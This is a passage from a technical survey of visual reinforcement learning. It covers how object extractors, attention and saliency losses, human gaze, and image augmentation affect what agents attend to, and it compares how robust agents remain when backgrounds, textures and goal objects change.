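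People can also delete too much. In Boxing, the researchers removed the information they considered unimportant, including each object's previous position, and the average score was 69 instead of 97. A previous position shows which way a boxer is moving, so it may have been more useful than they expected. Deleting the opponent in Pong also prevents the agent from seeing where the opponent is and aiming elsewhere, which is a legitimate strategy.

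### Objects learned from images

OCAtari works only for games whose memory someone has decoded. For other tasks, the extractor has to learn to find objects in images, usually without labels. Many of these extractors use slot attention. A slot is a short list of numbers meant to describe one object, and *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes slot attention as a competition between a fixed number of slots for parts of the image.

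Each location in the image divides its attention among the slots, with weights that sum to one. If a patch showing the ball has a matching score of 3 for slot A and 1 for slot B, a softmax gives A a weight of 0.88 and B a weight of 0.12. Each slot is then updated using mainly the locations that gave it high weight, and the process repeats a few times. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the slots, which encourages each slot to describe a coherent part of the scene. In the Atari attention layer of Mott and colleagues, each query instead divides its weight among locations, so most of the screen can receive almost none, whereas the slot method must assign every location's full weight to the slots.

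This training uses no reward, so a slot is as likely to describe a distraction as a target. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested what such slots contribute. They trained several extractors on random scenes of simple shapes, then trained PPO agents on the extractors' outputs. In one task, the agent had to reach a blue square without touching other objects. In another, it had to find the object that had no duplicate in the scene, which might be a green square in one episode and a blue triangle in the next.

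Slots helped a lot in the second kind of task, where the agent must compare every object with every other. Agents with slots did almost as well as agents given the true state of the scene, while agents that divided the image into fixed regions failed. In the first kind of task, slots gave no clear advantage, and nearly all the methods succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Separating objects makes them easier to compare, but an agent must still learn from reward which one to pursue. Yoon and colleagues always used the same target in the blue-square task, so they did not test which of its properties the agents followed. A researcher could change the target's colour and shape separately to find out, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow gem and the red line.

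Newer extractors build slots from the features of large pretrained image networks instead of raw pixels. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) uses such slots to control robots and keeps the image networks fixed while the policy trains, so that differences in performance reflect the representation. Other extractors use motion or depth to keep each slot on the same object throughout a video.

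### When the extractor makes mistakes

An object-based agent can only be as reliable as its list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse extractor by making it miss objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as agents trained without them in every game except Kangaroo.

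These errors are fairly easy to cope with. An object that disappears at random in one frame usually reappears in the next, and a 3-pixel error is small compared with a 16-pixel-tall Pong paddle. But real extractors can make the same mistake every time. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that small objects, such as the cubes a robot has to handle, often merge with the robot or the background because they cover only a few patches of the image. Its remedy is to supply object masks and assign a patch to an object if the object covers more than 15% of the patch.

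Mistakes can also depend on what the agent is doing. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a system that describes each object with separate numbers for its position, size and appearance. It reconstructed images well, even those with combinations of shape and colour absent from its training data. However, a simulated robot arm that used the system learned to reach a cube but then struggled to grasp and lift it. DreamerV3, an agent that does not represent objects separately, did better.

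Ferraro and colleagues looked at 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The numbers describing the object began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but could not yet have moved it. They suspect that the agent failed to grasp the object because the nearby arm distorted these numbers just when the agent needed them. They have not tested this by correcting the numbers and retraining the agent, and they trained each design only twice.

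A learned extractor also weakens masking's guarantee that the background can't affect the agent's actions. OCAtari reads its boxes from the game's memory, so changing the background doesn't change them. A learned extractor takes the background as input, so a new texture might cause it to miss an object or draw a box around nothing. The agent's actions would then depend on pixels it never receives. The same happens in Tang and colleagues' hard-attention agent, where discarded patches help determine which patches are kept.

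In Pong, an extractor that consistently merged the ball with the background would delete the ball from every frame. The agent could then learn to follow only the opponent's paddle, and because that works in the ordinary game, its score would not reveal the mistake.

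## Can training teach an agent where to look?

Deleting parts of the image means deciding in advance what the agent may see. Researchers can instead leave the whole image available and change the training. Most of them add a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = L_task + λ · L_focus

L_task is the ordinary loss, L_focus is meant to be lower when the agent depends on the right parts of the image, and λ sets the balance between them. No method can directly compute which parts are right, so each uses a substitute signal.

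In the invented Pong game, the agent that follows the ball and the agent that follows the paddle earn the same reward. Adding a term to the loss can therefore steer training away from the shortcut of following the paddle only if that term is lower for the agent that follows the ball.

### Random changes to the image

Random image augmentation is the simplest approach and needs no extra term. It alters each training frame but keeps the training target the same, so the network has to give similar outputs for pictures that look different. One common alteration shifts the frame by a few pixels. Random convolution passes it through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but keeps the overall shapes, and random overlay blends it with an unrelated photograph. For a network that estimates Q-values, the loss becomes

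(Q(τ(s), a) − y)²

where τ(s) is the altered frame and y is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted estimate of later reward. A method called SVEA alters the frames used for Q but not those used for y.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, measured how far the benefit extends. They trained agents to control simulated bodies in one fixed scene, then tested them with new colours or video backgrounds and scored them out of 1,000. For a task that involves keeping an object spinning with a robotic finger, they trained agents with SODA, which makes the features of altered and unaltered frames match. When the frames were altered by random convolution, the agents scored 892 with new colours but only 363 with a video background. With random overlay, they scored 793 and 695. Each alteration mainly protected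 the agents against changes that resembled it.

Choosing an augmentation also means deciding what the agent should ignore. Random recolouring could teach a Ms. Pac-Man agent to treat edible and deadly ghosts alike. In Pong, shifting or recolouring the frame leaves the ball and the opponent's paddle visible at matching heights, so neither would discourage an agent from following the paddle instead of the ball.

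### Saliency as a training target

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, put the agent's own saliency map into the loss. They compute a gradient map of the Q-value and keep only the top 5% of pixels, or 2% in tasks with small objects. This gives a mask M of ones and zeros. The consistency loss then compares the Q-value of the full frame with that of the masked frame:

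L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

Another loss trains a small decoder to predict M from the features of an augmented frame. This loss is low if the features still contain enough information to locate the important pixels after a photograph has covered the scene.

The researchers added both losses to SAC, a standard method for continuous actions, and trained agents on five tasks without distractions. On the hardest test, which replaces the background, the ground and the shadows with video, plain SAC averaged 126 points. The consistency loss alone raised this to 362 and the prediction loss alone to 375, while both together raised it to 747. The prediction loss also raised the average in the ordinary scene from 543 to 940, so part of its benefit is better learning in general. The method did much worse than SODA in one recoloured version of a task where a robot arm puts a peg in a box, scoring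 −72 compared with SODA's 17.

However, the consistency loss favours agents that depend on few pixels, whether or not those pixels are relevant to the task. The paddle-follower's Q-values would depend on the opponent's paddle, so an accurate saliency map would highlight that paddle and the mask would keep it. Hiding everything else would leave the Q-values unchanged, so the loss would be zero. The ball-follower's loss would be zero for the same reason.

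Bertoin and colleagues discuss a related worry, that the first saliency maps are close to random because they come from an untrained network. They argue that a random selection of pixels usually keeps enough information to learn from, because neighbouring pixels are redundant, and that the maps improve as the Q-values do. This explains how training can start, but not why the maps would come to highlight the ball rather than the opponent's paddle when both predict the reward equally well.

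### Separating content from style

Wang and colleagues split the network's features into two lists of 100 numbers. The policy receives only the list μ, which should hold what matters for the task. The other list, ε, should hold everything else. Their method, T2RD, trains the split with three losses, in which a prime marks features from an augmented frame:

- Consistency, ‖μ′ₜ − μₜ‖², is low when augmentation leaves μ unchanged.
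- Cross-reconstruction, ‖zₜ − d(μ′ₜ, εₜ)‖², is low when a decoder d can rebuild the original frame's full features z from the augmented frame's μ and the original frame's ε. Any altered colours that leaked into μ′ would spoil the result.
- Dynamic prediction, ‖P(μ′ₜ, aₜ) − μₜ₊₁‖², is low when μ and the chosen action are enough to predict the next μ.

The dynamic prediction loss is supposed to remove visible but irrelevant things, such as the body's shadow. Why it would do so is unclear, since a shadow moves with the body and is about as easy to predict. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is also easy to predict from the ball, so these losses would not remove it from μ.

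The table shows averages of the scores that Wang and colleagues list for five tasks. DrQ and SVEA are augmentation methods, and SGQN is the saliency-guided method of Bertoin and colleagues.

| Method | New colours | Video background | Video background and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

T2RD has the best score in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test, but its average on the hardest test is below SGQN's. It trains with both random convolution and random overlay, which accounts for much of its lead elsewhere. With overlay alone, T2RD scored 464, 519 and 845 on three of the hardest tests, compared with 822, 544 and 851 for SGQN, which also used overlay. Training SVEA with both convolution and overlay nearly doubled its score on the hardest finger-spinning test, from 335 to 650.

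In the peg task, removing the dynamic prediction loss lowered the average score over four altered scenes the least, from 157 to 146. Removing cross-reconstruction lowered it to 135, and removing consistency lowered it to 120, though scores varied a lot between training runs. This suggests that T2RD's robustness comes more from ignoring surface appearance than from identifying what is relevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may fail where texture matters, such as when a robot navigates by terrain type.

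### What moves and what the agent controls

A network can also learn an attention mask without using the reward. Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, take two random frames from the same game, a source xₛ and a target xₜ, and train a network to rebuild the target mostly from the source. With Φ for a frame's features and Ψ for its mask, the decoder receives

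(1 − Ψ(xₛ)) · (1 − Ψ(xₜ)) · Φ(xₛ) + Ψ(xₜ) · Φ(xₜ)

The reconstruction combines background from the source frame with the masked places in the target frame. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. The penalty keeps the mask from covering the whole frame, so the loss is lowest when the mask covers only the places that differ between frames. The agent then multiplies its own image features by this mask.

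Agents with the mask learned faster and scored higher than ordinary A2C agents in the six games that Wu and colleagues show. To check the masks, they compared the strongest points with the objects' true positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the points matched 72% of the objects, and 52% of the points were on an object. For Transporter, an earlier method, the figures were 33% and 23%.

This is good evidence that the mask finds objects, but it doesn't show which ones the agent uses. In Pong, the ball, both paddles and the score display all change between frames, so the mask should cover all of them. A mask trained on one shooting game, Assault, also helped agents learn another, Carnival. The mask is therefore useful as a general object finder, but it can't show which objects matter for earning reward because it never depends on the reward.

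Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, use the agent's own actions as the signal. They start from DreamerV3, the agent with a learned simulator, and add an attention map that dims parts of each frame before the network encodes it. The map has 8 by 8 cells and depends on the agent's memory of earlier frames. Two extra losses train it. One penalises the average attention, so that the map stays small. The other, called inverse dynamics, is

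L_inv = ‖â − a‖²

where a is the action the agent took between two frames and â is a prediction of it from the change in the encoded features. If the map hides the parts of the image that reveal the action, the prediction fails and the loss rises.

Islam and Huber compared the agents on six tasks with plain backgrounds and with a new photographic background at every step.

| Task | Plain: DreamerV3 | Plain: TaskSense | Distracting: DreamerV3 | Distracting: TaskSense |
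|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

With distractions, the mean score rose by 23%, almost entirely because of three tasks. With plain backgrounds, it fell by 9%, and the Walker Run score fell by about a third. Islam and Huber describe the plain results as matching DreamerV3, but these drops are substantial. TaskSense also did better in Walker Run with distractions than without them, which is odd and suggests that its results vary a good deal between training runs.

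Inverse dynamics suits these tasks because the agent's own body is almost all that matters in them. In Pong, the movement of the agent's paddle alone reveals whether the action was up or down, so the loss would favour attention to the paddle and allow the ball to disappear, unless the losses for predicting reward kept it visible. Islam and Huber acknowledge that what reveals an action may differ from what matters for long-term reward.

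### Human gaze and human actions

People who play well usually know which objects matter, so an agent could learn where to look from their eye movements. Most work on this idea trains agents by imitation, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from the screen. Networks trained this way are especially prone to shortcuts. If the training images show the player's previous action, a network can predict most moves by copying that action, yet play badly on its own.

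Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving with an eye tracker. They turn the gaze points around each frame into a smooth mask g, in which points from earlier and later frames are fainter and wider. Later points help because people often look at an object just before it becomes important. The loss is

L = L_imitation + λ · (1/NM) · Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

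where ψ(oᵢ) is the activity in the last convolutional layer for frame oᵢ, φ turns it into a single map the size of the screen, N is the number of frames and M the number of pixels. The map should be bright where the person looked and dark elsewhere. Compared with the next best method, the improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger in Atari and 76% larger in driving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested Atari games with the previous action planted on the screen, a cue that the human players ignored.

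Earlier methods used gaze differently. AGIL gives the network a second copy of the image, multiplied by a gaze mask, so it needs a gaze estimate during play, whereas GABRIL uses gaze only in training. CGL penalises a network for ignoring places where people looked.

If players watch the ball in Pong, the gaze loss favours networks with strong activity at the ball's location, which none of the signals described so far would ensure. But later layers can ignore that activity. The improvement might also have a cause other than where people looked. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tested this by shuffling the gaze recordings between examples. The match with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, yet accuracy hardly changed (55.9% against 55.8%). A similar control with game-playing agents would show how much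 of the benefit depends on the gaze locations.

In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) used human attention to select what reinforcement learning agents see. One network learned which 16% of the image features were enough to predict a human player's next action. Another predicted where the player would look. They then trained agents on six Atari games, using each network's output to mask everything but the selected features. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with the full view scores 1, agents with the action-based mask scored 1.10, which was not significantly better than the full view (p = 0.238). Agents with the gaze mask scored 0.52, below the 0.68 of agents given the reverse of the action-based mask.

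Gaze seems a poor guide to which parts of the image can safely be deleted. In Enduro, people watch the distant road and keep track of their own car without looking at it, so a mask that keeps only what people look at can hide the car. This is less of a problem for GABRIL because it leaves the whole image visible.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced OREO, an imitation learning method that groups similar-looking parts of the image and hides whole groups at random during training. If the ball and the opponent's paddle fell into different groups, the network would sometimes have to predict the move from the ball alone. It would probably learn to use whichever object it could see, like the either-cue agent, and might still follow the paddle when both were visible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that adding their gaze loss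 improved OREO.

### Relevance measured by editing the image

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, turn the blur test itself into a training signal. They work with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After training it on 200 demonstrations per task, they freeze it, blur a region S of the image and measure how much worse it predicts the demonstrated action:

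r(S) = L_action(edited image) − L_action(original image)

A small network learns to predict which regions have high scores. The researchers then train the robot model further with an added loss term, the squared distance between its attention weights and these predictions.

In four tasks that require very precise movements, such as pushing a hose into an opening 0.4 mm wider than the hose, the success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5% over 200 trials. The share of attention inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. With extra bricks scattered around the target in one task, successes rose only from 13 to 15 out of 20, and under strong lighting both versions succeeded 11 times.

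Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect the original model's biases. If that model had learned a shortcut, blurring the misleading cue would make its predictions worse, and the method would direct even more attention to the cue. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) avoids this by using reward to train attention. It contrasts similar states that led to different returns, which shifts attention to the features that separate success from failure. But when two cues always change together, as in Pong, both separate success from failure equally well.

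### Paired views

Peng and colleagues supply the missing information by editing objects. For each camera image o during training, they make two more. In the task-preserving view, they remove stray objects and replace the background, while in the task-altering view they move or turn the object that the robot has to pick up. Their losses compare the policy's action distributions:

L_inv = E[D(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o_preserved))]

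L_sens = −E[min(c, D(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o_altered)))]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The invariance loss L_inv is low when irrelevant edits do not change the agent's actions. The sensitivity loss L_sens is low when moving the target changes them, and the cap c stops training from increasing the difference without limit. The total loss is L_PPO + αL_inv + βL_sens.

This combination can distinguish the two Pong policies. Suppose a trainer makes one view where only the opponent's paddle moves and another where only the ball moves. With the probabilities from the earlier example, each policy's divergence is about 2.5 for the object it follows and 0 for the other. If α and β are 1 and the cap is above 2.5, the added terms total −2.5 for the ball-follower and +2.5 for the paddle-follower. However, the trainer must already know that the ball matters and the paddle doesn't. A policy that moved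 away from the ball would also score −2.5, so the agent still has to learn the right response from the reward.

Peng and colleagues tested two pretrained robot models on picking up an object and putting it on a plate. With ordinary PPO training, the average success rate under new conditions was 77.9% for OpenVLA and 46.3% for π0.5. Their method raised these rates to 87.0% and 62.9%. The next table shows the effect of each loss on π0.5.

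| Success rate (%) | New table texture | New lighting | New target pose | More clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| Invariance loss only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Sensitivity loss only | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| Both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

Removing the sensitivity loss lowers success by 4 points on average, and removing the invariance loss lowers it by 15. Used on its own, the sensitivity loss lowered success with new target poses, the change it was meant to help with. This fits the concern that the loss encourages any change in action, including a wrong one. The improvement under new lighting is the most encouraging result, because none of the training pairs changed the lighting.

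The method requires labels showing which object each pixel belongs to, and Peng and colleagues took these labels from the simulator. A real robot would need a segmentation program to produce them, and that program could make mistakes.

### Circular evidence

Several of these papers present cleaner saliency or attention maps as evidence that the agent has learned to focus. This is weak evidence when the training loss rewarded clean maps. Suppose training rewards an extra branch of a Pong agent for marking the ball on an attention map. The branch can learn to do this perfectly while the policy, which shares only the early layers, continues to follow the opponent's paddle. The agent would then still fail against a motionless opponent, despite its ideal map.

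Bertoin and colleagues recognise the problem and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. So they also made maps with two methods they had not used in training, Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion, and those maps also concentrated on the simulated body. But neither method is fully independent of the training. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the same kind of gradient map that they trained on. Occlusion hides patches of the image, and the consistency loss had already trained the network to keep its Q-values when most of the image was hidden. The scores with video backgrounds are better evidence because they measure what the agent does.

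An independent test should measure actions or scores instead of maps, and use an edit that wasn't part of the training. If an agent was trained with blurring, for example, another blur test would prove little, but moving the target would be informative. The table lists the test on an object that came closest to this in each study.

| Study | Closest test to an independent object intervention |
|---|---|
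| Bertoin and colleagues | None; they changed backgrounds, colours and textures |
| Wang and colleagues | Recoloured bodies, with no object moved or removed |
| Wu and colleagues | None; they compared the mask with true object positions |
| Islam and Huber | None; they changed backgrounds and inspected attention maps |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | A misleading cue planted on the screen |
| Krauss and Yairi | None; they trained agents with the mask reversed |
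| Zhu and colleagues | Extra bricks around the target |
| Peng and colleagues | New target poses and extra objects, judged by success rate |

The robot studies by Zhu et al. and Peng et al. both vary where the objects are, and an arm can't reliably grasp an object in an unpredictable place without some information about its position. Success is therefore evidence that the arm uses the object, or something that moves with it. A simulated walker that copes with a new background gives no comparable evidence, because it may only have learned to ignore the background. The table doesn't show this difference.

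A stricter test would take little effort, since a version of Pong with a motionless opponent already exists. The method of Wu and colleagues would suit this test because it works with Atari agents and its mask should keep both the ball and the opponent's paddle. If its agents still beat the motionless opponent, hiding the static background would have helped them avoid the shortcut. If they lost, the mask would have kept the relevant objects without making the agents rely on the ball.

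## How well does the focus hold when textures change?

A texture change alters colours, patterns or materials but not the positions of objects or the rules of the game. Unless colour matters, as it does for the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the best action in each situation stays the same, so an agent that relies on the right objects does not need to act differently. Many agents do, and what we can conclude about their focus depends on which part of the scene changed.

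### Background, surfaces and target

Suppose a robot has to find the bed in a house. Someone could change the view outside the windows, repaint the walls, or replace the bed with one that looks different.

Changing the background, such as the view outside, tests whether the agent ignores what it doesn't need. Tang and Ha did this in CarRacing by replacing the grass with pictures. Passing such a test doesn't show that the agent uses what it does need, such as the bed.

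A change to the surfaces the agent navigates by is harder to interpret. The agent needs to know where the walls and floor are, but not what colour they are. If it fails after their textures change, it may no longer recognise the walls, or it may have been using the old textures as landmarks, which works well in an environment where they never change.

Changing how the target looks, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout or the objects that masked agents receive, tests whether the agent still recognises it. If the agent fails, it probably depended on the object's old appearance. If it passes, it may recognise the object in both forms, or it may not use the object at all, as when a robot has memorised the way to the bedroom and doesn't need to recognise the bed.

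### From Breakout to video backgrounds

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) showed early on that changing the background can badly affect an agent. They trained an agent that scored 302 on Breakout, then drew simple shapes on the background.

| Added to the background | Score | Score with redrawn frames |
|---|---|---|
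| A brick-sized rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

Training the agent further on the altered games took at least as long as training a new one. For the last column, the researchers instead trained a second network to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game. The agent itself was unchanged, so it had kept its skill at Breakout but could not apply it to the altered frames.

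This doesn't show where the agent had been looking, because redrawing a frame both removes the added shape and restores the familiar look of everything else. The agent may also have mistaken some of the shapes for objects, since a brick-sized rectangle looks much like a brick.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general problem its name. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent comes to depend on features of the picture that have no bearing on how the game works. They describe a frame as

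o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the state of the game, f produces the features that mean the same in every level, g_θ produces the decoration of level θ, and h combines the two. The decoration depends on s because it can carry real information about the game. In Sonic the Hedgehog, the clouds slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so within a training level they reveal how far he has come.

Saliency maps of their Sonic agent highlighted the clouds and, more strongly, the timer and scoreboard. The researchers also trained agents that could see only the scoreboard, and these still reached the target score on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40. These gains are modest,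 so the scoreboard was probably only one of several features that the agents had overfitted to.

Song and colleagues also studied a simple control problem in which the policy is linear and f and g_θ each reveal the whole state. A policy can take a share α of its action from f and 1 − α from g_θ, the decoration. On a single training level, every value of α gives the same actions, but only α = 1 works on all levels. They proved that ordinary training cannot remove the decorative share in the simplest version of the problem. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly as the square root of the number of decorative inputs. This is a concern for agents that learn from pixels, because the background often fills most of the screen.

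Later benchmarks replace the background with photographs or video, mostly in tasks where the agent controls a simulated body. An unrelated video can distract an agent, but the agent can't use it as a shortcut the way it can use Sonic's clouds. These benchmarks therefore test resistance to distraction, and a good score is little evidence that an agent would avoid a misleading cue.

Scores on these tests are now fairly high, but progress has been slow. On the hardest video test of one common benchmark, *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports an average of 797 out of 1,000 over five tasks, compared with 762 for an earlier method and 747 for the saliency-guided agents of Bertoin and colleagues in 2022. On the hardest colour test, it reports 806. The new method benefits from a separate network that removes the background and was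 trained on image pairs from the benchmark.

In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the highest average return so far on another benchmark, the Distracting Control Suite. Their agent compresses what it has seen into a short code and trains the code to predict the reward and the next code, instead of rebuilding the picture. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this training groups together situations with the same rewards and the same futures. But they point out that a code that stored every detail would satisfy the theory equally well, so the pressure to drop the background comes from the code's limited capacity.

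Many benchmarks also combine several kinds of change. *VIGOR* (2026), for example, uses seven kinds of distraction at two levels of difficulty, with changes to colour, lighting, background and camera position. An average over all of them doesn't show which change makes an agent fail.

### Five houses, one change at a time

To separate these effects, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, changed one visual factor at a time in five simulated houses. The agent had to find a bed in three of the houses, a fridge in another and a television in the last. It received a 128-by-128-pixel colour image and could step forward, turn, or tilt the camera. It succeeded if it got within 1.5 metres of the object, with the object in view, in at most 200 steps.

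The researchers trained eight types of agent five times each in every house. They then made copies of each house with new wall, floor and ceiling materials, new lighting, a new sky, new versions of the other objects, a new version of the goal object, or added clutter. They used the simulator to confirm that every copy had the same reachable floor area and the same number of goal objects. Each agent started from the same 25 positions and headings before and after the change, and none of these positions had been used in training.

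Two of the agent types learned from pixels with PPO, one of them with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue during training. Three used PPO on top of a frozen image network (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2) that had already learned general visual features from many images. The other three used a learned simulator: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (which plans a few steps ahead) and TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 features. The table shows their success rates.

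| Agent | No change | Clutter | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO, colour augmentation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO + I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO + MAE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
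| PPO + DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2 + DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The goal-object column covers only four houses because one bed had no replacement of the same size. Five DreamerV3 runs never learned their house, and only the last column includes them.

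On average, new surfaces lowered the success rate far more than any other change, and clutter didn't lower it at all. The effect of new surfaces varied widely between houses, with the mean success rate falling from 0.96 to 0.87 in one and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Each house was tested with only one set of new surfaces, so it is impossible to tell whether the second house was harder to navigate or its new surfaces were more confusing. But whichever house is left out, new surfaces still lower the average success rate by 21 to 33 percentage points, and no other single change lowers it by more than 10.

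Replacing the goal object hurt the PPO agent that learned from pixels alone as much as repainting the whole house did. In the house with the fridge, its success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.33, evidently because it had learned to find one particular fridge. The new fridge also had a slightly different shape, which changed the distance to its surface by up to 0.49 metres, but this can't be the main cause of the drop, since TD-MPC2 still succeeded 99% of the time in the same house.

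### Small changes, large effects

The goal object fills little of the view, so replacing it changes few pixels. Srivastava and colleagues measured the size of each change by how far it shifted the distribution of colours in the agent's view, on a scale of 0 to 255. In one of the houses with a bed, the new bed shifted the colours by about 1 level, and the pixel-based PPO agent's performance fell by 41 percentage points. New surfaces in the same house shifted the colours by about 71 levels, and its performance fell by 14 points.

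Across all the altered houses, larger colour shifts went with larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between repainted houses and the rest. It is only 0.37 among changes that leave the surfaces alone and 0.11 among those that include a repaint, so we can't predict how harmful a texture change will be from how different the picture looks.

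Colour augmentation gave no reliable gain. With new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects together, the augmented PPO agents succeeded 35% of the time and the ordinary ones 29%. The difference in how much their success rates fell has a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 14 points. Halfway through training, the augmented agents had been 20 points ahead in the same test. They also did better when only the sky or the goal object changed, but no better with new surfaces. This fits the earlier evidence that augmentation mainly protects against changes like those in training, because shifting the hue of a whole image doesn't resemble putting a new material on the walls.

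The losses from the separate changes also don't add up to the loss from all of them combined. For the PPO agent that learned from pixels, the separate losses sum to 0.94, but the combined loss is only 0.64. Several changes can each make the agent fail from the same starting position, and the sum counts that failure once for each change. For TD-MPC2, the separate losses sum to 0.34, and the combined loss is 0.45. This could happen if the agent can find its way by either the walls or the objects and gets lost only when both look different. But the excess is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance.

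TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 features was the most robust agent, with a success rate of 0.83 after all the changes, but only 0.50 in the hardest house. Frozen features alone don't explain its robustness, since the agents with I-JEPA and MAE features did about as badly as the one that learned from pixels. Planning may have helped, but TD-MPC2 and PPO also differ in how they learn and in how many parameters they train.

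The researchers measured success rather than attention, and the goal object never moved. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore have memorised where the bed was and used the walls to work out its own position. Such an agent would do well with a new bed and badly with new walls, which is roughly how TD-MPC2 performed. It wouldn't even have to recognise the bed, because an episode ends in success as soon as the bed is close and in view. TD-MPC2's success rate of 0.98 with a new goal object is weak evidence that it recognises beds in general.

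### Attention that the background can't attract

A large background can dominate an agent's features even when it doesn't affect the reward. DreamerV3 learns partly by rebuilding each frame from its features, and a detailed background that covers most of the frame produces most of the error. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) changes DreamerV3 to prevent this.

In their agent, StarWM, four learned queries each spread one unit of attention over an 8 by 8 grid of image features. The attended features go to the part of the network that predicts the future, and the policy learns from those predictions. A separate branch handles the rest of the picture, and the agent discards its output when it predicts ahead. The network rebuilds the frame from both:

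F = M ⊙ F_attended + (1 − M) ⊙ F_rest

M is the total attention at each location, capped at 1. The reconstruction error trains the contents of both branches but can't change the attention weights, so a background doesn't attract attention just by being large.

Two other losses train the attention. One is an inverse dynamics loss, for predicting the agent's action from two consecutive frames, as in TaskSense. The other is a contrastive loss, which makes the attended features of consecutive frames more alike than those of randomly chosen frames. A variant called StarWM-R adds a third loss, for predicting the reward.

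Zhang and colleagues trained agents on six body-control tasks with video in the background, either played in order or shuffled so that every step showed a random frame. The table gives averages of their reported scores. R2-Dreamer is a version of DreamerV3 that doesn't reconstruct the input image.

| Agent | Plain background | Video in order | Shuffled video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
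| R2-Dreamer | – | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | – | 538 | 542 |

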